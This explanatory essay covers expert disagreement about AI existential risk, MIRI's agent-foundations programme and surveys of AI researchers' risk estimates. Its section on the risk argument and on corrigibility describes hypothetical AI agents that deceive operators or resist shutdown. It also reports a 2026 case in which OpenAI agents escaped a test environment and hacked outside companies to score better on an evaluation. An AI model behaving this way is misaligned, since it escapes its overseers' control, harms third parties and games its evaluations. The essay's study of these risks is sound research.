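# Dissenting expert views on AI safety and objections to MIRI's research

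## What the safety community holds and what MIRI worked on

AI safety is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want without causing serious harm. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes a broad field that includes making self-driving cars crash less often, governance, and machines far more intelligent than people, which nobody has built yet. Part of the field is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the work on alignment comes from people who fear an existential risk from AI, meaning a chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. They often state their own probability of such a catastrophe, called their p(doom).

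The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and was among the first organisations to work on AI safety. For years it mainly produced mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason, decide and stay reliable, under a programme called "agent foundations". Many AI researchers and philosophers think the fear behind this work is mistaken or overblown, while others share the fear but think the mathematics is irrelevant to it.

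### The argument for existential risk

Versions of the argument differ in emphasis, but most of them rest on four premises:

1. Very capable AI is coming: systems that outdo people at reasoning, planning and science.
2. Such systems will pursue goals, choosing actions for their effects on the world.
3. Those goals may not be ours.
4. We may be unable to correct the system once it is running.

If all four hold, a system with superior abilities could be working towards the wrong end with nobody able to stop it.

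The case for expecting very capable AI has become easier to make since MIRI first made it. In a 2016 fundraising post, MIRI said only that smarter-than-human AI might be 15 or 150 years away, and that progress would probably speed up near the human level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites coding agents that already do a good share of AI engineering. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and the runaway version of this loop is called an intelligence explosion. According to the paper, the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible. The paper also cites opposing views, including the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which it describes as perhaps one of the two strongest replies available, and sceptics who note that brilliant ideas must still pass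 through procurement and production.

MIRI's founding document, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), gives much less defence of the claim that such systems will pursue goals. It mostly assumes agents that have goals and examines what follows. That was a natural way to write about AI in 2014, but it is less obviously the right way to describe a program trained to continue text. A reader who doubts the claim about goals can reject the argument without disputing anything else in it.

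Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the mismatch between an AI system's goals and human ones with an imagined superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer. It steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but the second half of that goal depends on a lot of shared human knowledge that nobody wrote down. They argue that even a system that understood what its designers meant would not necessarily share their purpose, just as people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

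The fear that people could not correct such a system draws on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. An agent can reach nearly any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. On this view, a superintelligent agent would have an incentive to deceive its operators or resist repair under most goals one could write down, even if it did not hate people or want power for its own sake.

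Because the conclusion needs every premise, the probabilities multiply, and people who disagree moderately about each premise can report very different values of p(doom). Someone who gives each premise 90 per cent, assuming that the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 66 per cent. At 70 per cent for each, the result is 24 per cent, and at 30 per cent it is below 1 per cent. These numbers are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

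### Who the safety community is

Here, "the mainstream safety community" means the people who accept some version of this argument as a reason to act now. In 2014 they were a small group, mostly MIRI and a few philosophers, including Nick Bostrom. Soares and Fallenstein, who cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* throughout, described their subject as "uncrowded". In 2016 MIRI employed seven technical researchers on a yearly budget of about $1.75 million. It could also name leading AI scientists who had voiced similar concerns, such as Stuart Russell, Shane Legg and Geoffrey Hinton, though voicing concern did not necessarily mean working on the problem full time.

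By 2022 the field had branches, and Rice and Manheim's map shows MIRI's approach as one of four under alignment, beside interpretability (finding out what happens inside a trained model), value learning, and iterated amplification (using AI help to extend human oversight to stronger systems). The large AI companies now have their own safety staff, with job titles like "Alignment Stress-Testing Lead" at Anthropic and "Director of Alignment and Risk" at Meta. Governments have joined too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes an alignment research agenda, and one part of it, *Learning Theory*, concerns how training shapes a model's behaviour in settings that the training did not cover. Most of the people who joined the field later came to it through questions like this one, about the learning systems that companies build, so the mainstream of 2026 shares MIRI's worry far more than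 its methods.

Two public statements give some idea of how far the worry has spread. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The aim was to let worried experts know that many others were worried too. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff checked each signature by email or personal contact, and no leader from Meta had signed.

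The other statement is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They say there is "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing the automation of AI research, if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. This time Meta's chief scientist signed, along with Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

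A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This timing matters for interpreting the count. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

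After the 2023 sentence was signed, nobody could fairly say that no serious AI scientist believed in the risk. But the sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, so someone with a p(doom) of 1 per cent and someone at 90 per cent could both sign it sincerely. Some signatories of the 2026 letter left comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication, and their views range about as widely. One Anthropic employee did not think the current pace dangerous yet. Another called the whole enterprise "insane and suicidal". A Google researcher signed despite expecting that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes the most likely.

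Signatures are much worse evidence of how many people disagree. By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatories. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced a rough calculation by Andrew Trask that compared an early count with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
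| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | about 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The Google row is less reliable than it looks, because the list of signatories gives their employer only as "Google" and includes people from Google Cloud, while the staff figure seems to cover DeepMind alone. Even with perfect figures, it would be hard to tell why the other 96 per cent did not sign. Some presumably disagree. Others may never have seen the letter, worried about their jobs (267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous), or found the text too weak. To learn how opinion divides, someone has to ask the same question of people who did not volunteer an answer.

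### The problems MIRI chose

MIRI presented its programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), along with six supporting papers. In 2016 it renamed the overview "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. Most of the programme falls under highly reliable agent design, the search for the theory needed to build an agent that works as intended. The rest concerns agents that tolerate their makers' mistakes, and ways for an agent to learn what people value.

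In decision theory, an agent works out what would happen after each available action and takes the best. Soares and Fallenstein show why the first step is hard, using a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed and so recommends defection. But the two programs are identical and must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A similar problem arises if the other program matches only 98 per cent of the time. With payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a player who defects against a cooperator, who gets 0, an agent that counts on the match expects an average of 2.94 from cooperating and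 1.08 from defecting. Whether an agent *should* count on the match is disputed, because its move has no physical effect on the other program. MIRI's answer became functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run.

A stranger difficulty arises when an agent can prove things about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Its program searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. Now let *P* be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose that *P* had a proof. The agent would find it and take the 5. The first half of *P*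 would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Hence if *P* is provable, *P* is true, and the agent can prove that much. Löb's theorem states that whenever a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it can prove *P* itself:

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*, where □ means "it is provable that".

So *P* has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and wrongly take the $5. Letting the agent search longer therefore does not prevent the error.

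Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a Rube Goldberg machine inside a box. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can handle a reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box, but not one who has the full blueprint and still cannot tell where the ball will come out. The theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows everything its design implies. Real reasoners nearly always know more facts than they can work out the consequences of, for instance when they guess what a piece of software will do before they run it. "Logical Induction" (2016), MIRI's best-known result on this problem, gives a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved.

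Most theory also treats an agent as standing outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and buttons. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can change her and she can change herself. The theory of agents like Alexei is well developed. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI considers every computable environment, gives a program of length *ℓ* the weight 2^(−*ℓ*) so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and it is not part of any of the worlds it considers. MIRI wanted a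 comparable theory for agents like Emmy. Its 2016 post records a "very ambitious" benchmark of developing, by 2020, a version of AIXI that lives inside its environment.

An agent that can build or become something smarter than itself needs a reason to trust that successor. It cannot check the successor's every move in advance, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. An agent that relies on formal proof cannot justify this trust by proving that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot establish that its own proofs are reliable, or those of a successor that uses the same system. MIRI named the study of such cases Vingean reflection, after the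 novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own.

Corrigibility means accepting correction, and the toy case is an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent expects to achieve more of its goal by running than by stopping, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. Its designers could reward it for shutting down, but if the reward is too large, it has a reason to press the button itself. They need to give it preferences under which it shuts down on command and gains nothing by causing or preventing the command. Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference tries to balance these two incentives exactly, but Soares and Fallenstein call it a partial solution. They also doubt that penalties for deception would work, since an agent could mislead people in ways that the official definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

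### Why MIRI started there

None of these puzzles involves a neural network, and their connection to preventing a catastrophe may not be obvious to a newcomer. MIRI's stated reason for studying them starts with a distrust of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary algorithm design an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed that option. Soares and Fallenstein argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough when a system is cleverer than its makers, and that one also needs to understand what problem the system is solving and why it should be expected to solve it.

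MIRI's researchers compare the state of AI to computer chess before anyone had a theory of it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but Shannon's description lets programmers understand what their shortcuts approximate. MIRI wanted to develop a similar theory for general intelligence.

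Soares and Fallenstein chose theoretical problems on which progress was already possible, that few others were studying, that bore on safety in particular, and that people could not safely leave to AI systems. The last criterion explains the prominence of corrigibility, since people could not trust a machine that has reason to deceive its makers to solve the problem of deceptive machines. The chosen problems meet the third criterion least well. Soares and Fallenstein admit that decision theory and logical uncertainty strike some readers as general AI theory, and that progress there might help people build capable systems of any sort. They argue that people could build capable systems without the theory but probably could not align them.

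Companies went on to build powerful systems with little theory of why they work, but this does not necessarily refute MIRI's approach. Soares and Fallenstein expected that it might happen. They wrote that "poorly understood heuristics" might suffice for superintelligence, but that the result would then be unlikely to be safe. In its 2016 post, MIRI said more bluntly that the designs people could align are a small target in a very wide space, and that it was pessimistic about hitting that target without methods "more theoretically principled" than the machine learning of the day. The crux (the question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute) is therefore whether a theory of ideal agents would help anyone align the systems that companies build. The programme's case on this question was weak. Rice and Manheim, who tried to state it as clearly as they could, report that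 its proponents had been vague about how the theory would help and sometimes gave several different accounts. MIRI has since changed strategy.

### Four kinds of dissent

Some dissenters think the risk is small because they reject at least one of the four premises, or assign them all such low probabilities that the product is negligible. Thorstad, for example, argues against the intelligence explosion.

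Others say that the risk may be real but that harms such as discrimination, lost privacy or misinformation should come first. Someone could accept the whole argument for the risk and still hold this view, because it is about priorities. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to preempt this objection by urging work on present and future dangers together, but that persuades only those who think there is enough attention and money for both.

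A third group accepts the danger but doubts that MIRI's research will reduce it. They agree that alignment is hard, but do not think it follows that researchers should study idealised agents.

The remaining dissenters think MIRI is too pessimistic. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the 2026 letter as too soft, and said experts were divided between those who see a 2–20 per cent chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90 per cent. By his account, his opponents include people who put the chance as high as one in five, but they disagree with him about whether ordinary work can reduce that chance. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team on AI oversight at Google, signed the letter and commented that oversight is "a tractable problem" given more research and time. Soares, in his clause-by-clause response to the letter, asked how oversight would solve anything.

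These positions combine freely, so one cannot be inferred from another. Rice and Manheim cite Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google, among the critics of MIRI's programme; his objections seem to concern the hope for a theory of rationality precise enough to build an aligned agent from. Shah also signed "Pacing the Frontier", which includes the sentence about AI development outrunning human control. A commenter on MIRI's 2016 post called the evidence that MIRI did good research "pretty thin on the ground", but also wanted a diversity of approaches to AI risk. Neither critic's doubts about the mathematics support the view that the danger is imaginary.

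## What surveys of AI researchers find

Open letters reveal little about the researchers who did not sign them, so several groups have surveyed large numbers of AI researchers about the dangers of AI. The teams behind the two largest surveys asked different questions, so their results, which look contradictory, could both be true of the same people. In the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, the median researcher saw a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. In the other, by University College London (UCL), about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

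### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to everyone it can reach who has published at certain leading venues. These were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the first two rounds, and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023. Most of the questions have stayed nearly the same, so readers can compare the rounds.

The team asks when respondents expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Since 2022 it has also asked how likely they think AI progress is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The respondent counts below come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on the 2024 round. The dates come from a detailed report by Portfolio, a Hungarian business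 news site.

| Round | Respondents | Share of those invited who answered | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | just over 20% | 2061 | 5% (different question) |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers each divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers: 20 per cent for extremely good, 25 for good on balance, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad on balance and 5 for extremely bad (for example, human extinction). These do not add up to 100 because each median was taken separately. The typical respondent thought a good outcome much more likely than a bad one,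 but still gave disaster a 1 in 20 chance.

The same researchers were mostly unconvinced by the argument for an intelligence explosion. Half of those asked said it was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29 per cent said it was likely or quite likely. The median estimate of 5 per cent for the worst outcome therefore doesn't mean that the field had accepted the argument that worries MIRI. Some respondents may have been thinking of other routes to catastrophe, and some may just have been reluctant to rule anything out.

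In the 2023 survey, 1,321 people answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Reporters who quote only the mean make the typical researcher sound too frightened, but quoting only the median leaves out that minority.

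AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but that cannot be right because its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3. The team also pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent of these answers were 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent were 25 per cent or higher. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, gives the same median and a rounded mean of 18.

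Concern seems to have grown somewhat over the year among the researchers who answered, but by much less than the doubling of the median from 5 to 10 per cent suggests. People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability like this, so the median can jump that far when only a few of them change their minds. If 51 per cent of 1,489 people answered 10 or more, about 15 or 20 of them switching to 5 would have been enough to pull the median back below 10. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points, from 16.2 to 18.3.

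Expectations about timing moved much further. In 2016 the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. By the end of 2024 that had fallen to 18 years, with the largest drop between 2022 and 2023. Researchers have therefore moved much closer to the safety community's premise that very capable AI is coming.

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. In 2024, AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent. Respondents were much less divided on safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more or much more of it.

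### The UCL survey

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, set out to learn what researchers themselves think is important. They collected 43,325 papers from the AI sections of a large online preprint archive, posted between January 2020 and February 2024, and wrote to 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, chosen at random. They surveyed a wider range of people than AI Impacts did, including engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects, as well as people who build models. The survey ran for a month in summer 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

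About 87 per cent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks overall, and 9 per cent thought that the risks were greater. Among the British public in 2023, the corresponding figures were 57 and 28 per cent.

The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box. It sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three categories for a single answer. The most common were:

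- malicious use, 10.6 per cent
- misuse, 9.9 per cent
- misinformation, 8.8 per cent
- the effect on jobs, 7.1 per cent

Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent, below hype, bias and privacy. The team counted alignment and control separately, at 4.0 per cent.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presented these results to a wider public with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". This claims too much, because someone can be quite concerned about a risk that isn't their greatest worry. The blank box was a good way to find out what comes to mind first, but it gave no information about how the other 97 per cent regarded existential risk.

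The ranking also depends on how the team divided the answers into categories. "Disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) was separate from "existential risk", although AI Impacts puts permanent disempowerment and extinction into one question. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together total at most 8.4 per cent, slightly less than misinformation and more than jobs. The total may be lower because one answer could fall under two of the headings, and some people who wrote about alignment were presumably thinking of bad automated decisions rather than existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues also combine categories, and count nearly 25 per cent of answers that mention bad or excessive use by people. However the answers are grouped, more researchers put the users of AI first than the AI itself.

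About half of the respondents (51 per cent) thought that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. The team did not define the term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. This is roughly what one would expect if many researchers dismiss existential risk because they don't expect AGI. That can't be the whole explanation, since the great majority of those who did expect AGI also named a different main worry.

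### How both results can be true

In an invented example, ten researchers take both surveys. Each gives a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, then names their greatest worry.

| Researcher | Probability | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Hype |
| B | 1% | Biased decisions |
| C | 2% | Chatbots that invent facts |
| D | 5% | Fake news |
| E | 10% | Job losses |
| F | 10% | Criminals using AI |
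| G | 15% | Fake news |
| H | 20% | Power in the hands of a few companies |
| I | 40% | Armies using AI |
| J | 80% | AI that nobody can control |

The median is 10 per cent and the mean is 18.3 per cent, similar to those in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. Yet only J ranks an AI catastrophe first. E thinks a catastrophe is possible but job losses are nearly certain, and G sees fake news every day.

The share naming the catastrophe can't be 3 per cent in a group of ten, but a sample of ten such groups would have a hundred researchers, ten of them like Researcher J. Of those ten, three might write "human extinction" in the blank box, four that nobody knows how to align these systems, and three that the companies are moving too fast. A team that sorted the answers as O'Donovan and colleagues did would report 3 per cent for existential risk and 4 per cent for alignment and control, although the median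 probability would still be 10 per cent. Researcher I might be thinking of a war that ends civilisation, but the team would count that answer under malicious use.

A reasonable objection to this reconciliation is that a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is, on average, a loss of some 800 million lives, which is far worse than any plausible amount of fake news. Someone who believed in that 10 per cent should presumably put it first. It might be that E and F don't mean their numbers, or that people worry about what they see around them and can do something about, so their worries are a poor guide to what they believe. Neither survey can settle which explanation is right.

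Better evidence that the surveys agree comes from another AI Impacts question, which asked how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserved. In Portfolio's account of the 2024 round, 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The shares were between 69 and 72 per cent for dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools, authoritarian control and growing inequality, and 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. This question is more like UCL's, and it produced a similar ordering, with existential danger well below misinformation. But 46 per cent is far higher than UCL's 3 per cent, and hardly any of the researchers who regarded misaligned AI as a serious concern would have had a reason to mention it in UCL's blank box.

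O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey with similar results, in which Bao, Calice and Brossard grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21 per cent were simply positive, and about 10 per cent were sceptical.

### How much the wording matters

The AI Impacts surveys show a large framing effect, meaning that answers changed with the wording of the question. Some respondents were asked when high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, would arrive, and others were asked when every occupation would become fully automatable. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. In 2024, the median date for a 50% chance was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years. In 2023, the gap was 69 years. The definitions differ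 somewhat, but the survey team does not know why the gap is so large.

The 2042 date is therefore not a reliable measure of what researchers expect, because another wording of the question yields a date two generations later. The shift towards earlier dates is a more reliable finding because it appears under both wordings. The date for occupations moved from 2116 to 2098 between 2023 and 2024.

Answers to the risk questions also depend on wording, though less so. Grace explains the design in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods. In 2023 the team gave each respondent one of three versions at random. One was the general question, one asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, and one asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so answers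 to the third version should be no higher than answers to the others. Its median was 10 per cent, while the other two had medians of 5 per cent. This is probably because the third version included a story of how the outcome would come about, and people find an outcome more believable when they have such a story.

Grace uses the three versions to defend the headline result. She argues that if the median is at least 5 per cent in all of them, the typical researcher puts the general risk at 5 per cent or more. That seems right, but all three versions ask for a percentage, and people may be bad at expressing very small chances that way. A respondent who thinks extinction extremely unlikely might write "5%" to mean "hardly any".

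Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) showed a group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The group's estimate was almost a million times lower than with the usual question. A drop of that size would turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million.

Grace doubts that this happened in her survey. She points out that people who mean "practically zero" and feel obliged to enter a whole number would more naturally write 0 or 1, and that many respondents gave answers far above 5, which they could hardly have meant as tiny. She also notes that respondents who had already thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher probabilities, whereas one would expect lower ones if reflection made people see that their numbers were silly.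 These are decent arguments, but they explain the high answers better than the ones around 5 per cent. She adds that, to her knowledge, nobody has observed the effect a second time. Giving half of the next survey's respondents the "1 in X" version could settle the matter.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the form of the question. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also say that the question excludes other ways of thinking about risk, and that AI Impacts has "a focus on existential risk".

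Some of this criticism is mistaken. AI Impacts publishes the spread of answers along with the averages, and a chart in Grace's *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) gives each 2016 respondent a separate column. The survey also includes questions about misinformation and inequality, which half of the 2023 respondents saw before any mention of extinction. But the doubt about expertise is reasonable, because building image classifiers does not teach anyone the odds of human extinction. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, and remarks that researchers' predictions vary so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists the same weakness and gives the example of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project whose experts disagree just as widely.

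Grace defends the survey as having a more modest use. Its thousands of answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, which could reassure the public if it were true. The answers disprove this whether or not the researchers are good at forecasting, and that is probably the best reason to run such a survey. However, this defence does not justify using the "10 per cent" figure in a calculation.

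The answers also leave some doubt about what respondents feared. The phrase about disempowerment covers futures in which everyone is alive but people no longer run the world. Grace concedes that respondents may assign only a small share of the probability to literal extinction, and that headlines about a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

### Who did not answer

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 85 per cent of the people invited did not answer, and in 2024, 90 per cent did not. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have given lower risk estimates if they had.

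Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), refused to take part because he thought many of the questions reflected the point of view of people already worried about existential risk. Each refusal for this reason leaves a sceptical answer out of the results.

AI Impacts tries to prevent this by hiding the topic. Grace recalls that the 2016 invitation mentioned "progress in the field" and offered money, and that people learned the survey would ask about extinction only once they were in it. The 2023 invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress, and the team offered $50 and sent many reminders. About 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. If the extinction questions had badly annoyed sceptics, more of them would presumably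 have quit at that point.

Some people may never have started the survey because they recognised Grace's name or her links to the safety community. In 2022 she sent invitations under several names and logos, including MIRI's, and found no systematic difference in the response, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment. The most useful check is in the AI Impacts FAQ. In 2023 the team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. Safety enthusiasts were probably more likely than average to respond, but there were too few of them to produce the median.

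This check is much less useful for researchers like Dietterich, because someone who finds the whole subject silly and deletes the email will not be among the respondents who have thought about it "very little". Grace thinks such people are few. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10 per cent of non-respondents, and she thinks even that figure is unlikely.

In 2023, 15 of every 100 people invited answered. Suppose that 10 per cent of the other 85, or 8.5 people, stayed away out of scorn and would have answered zero, and that everyone else resembles the respondents. The median of all 100 would then fall at the respondents' 45th percentile, because (50 − 8.5) ÷ 91.5 is about 0.45. According to Grace, the answer at that percentile was still 5 per cent, so the claim that the median researcher gave at least 5 per cent would hold.

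The 2024 median of 10 per cent would not hold up if sceptics were less likely to respond. Only 51 per cent of the pooled answers put the risk of AI ending or permanently disempowering humanity at 10 per cent or more, so almost any surplus of sceptics among non-respondents would bring the true share below half. If researchers who held that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be 34 per cent. The share who put the risk at 25 per cent or more would fall from 26 per cent to about 17 per cent, or one researcher in six. The size of that minority is uncertain, but it remains substantial even under this rather harsh assumption, and only an extraordinary bias could account for all of it.

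Surveys can also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the results predict powerful AI sooner than most researchers expect. AI Impacts found that in 2023, people with first degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

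Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey, and she is right about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited. Only 5,318 finished, which is 5.3 per cent, and the 4,260 responses in the analysis are 4.3 per cent. Three in ten of those who started the UCL survey did not finish it, compared with one in twenty for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. UCL offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report any attempt to compare respondents with non-respondents, though they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

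It is hard to guess which way this pushed the UCL results. A survey about responsibility and the public might attract researchers who care about the social effects of AI and who might put jobs and misinformation ahead of extinction, or it might attract people with all kinds of worries about AI. Grace also calls UCL's choice of population opaque, but the 2026 paper describes the selection clearly enough. UCL's larger sample of four thousand answers reduces the random error to almost nothing, but it does not reduce the bias from who chose to respond.

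### Surveys of people who already worry

Safety researchers give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the AI safety and existential risk communities, surveyed the participants. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of an existential catastrophe was 25 per cent.

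That is two and a half times the median in the latest AI Impacts survey. A higher figure is to be expected, because people come to such a summit when they take the danger seriously, the organisers choose whom to invite, and the published results leave out anyone who preferred to keep an answer private. The 59 answers are good evidence of what the leaders of the safety community believe, but they are not evidence that the leaders are right. Outsiders may be surprised that the typical leader in a field devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe thinks there will probably not be one.

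Earlier surveys of this community were skewed in a similar way. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, a post about a survey of people working on the long-term risks of AI, compared the survey's results with about 15 earlier estimates published by others. The survey's results were roughly the fourth highest.

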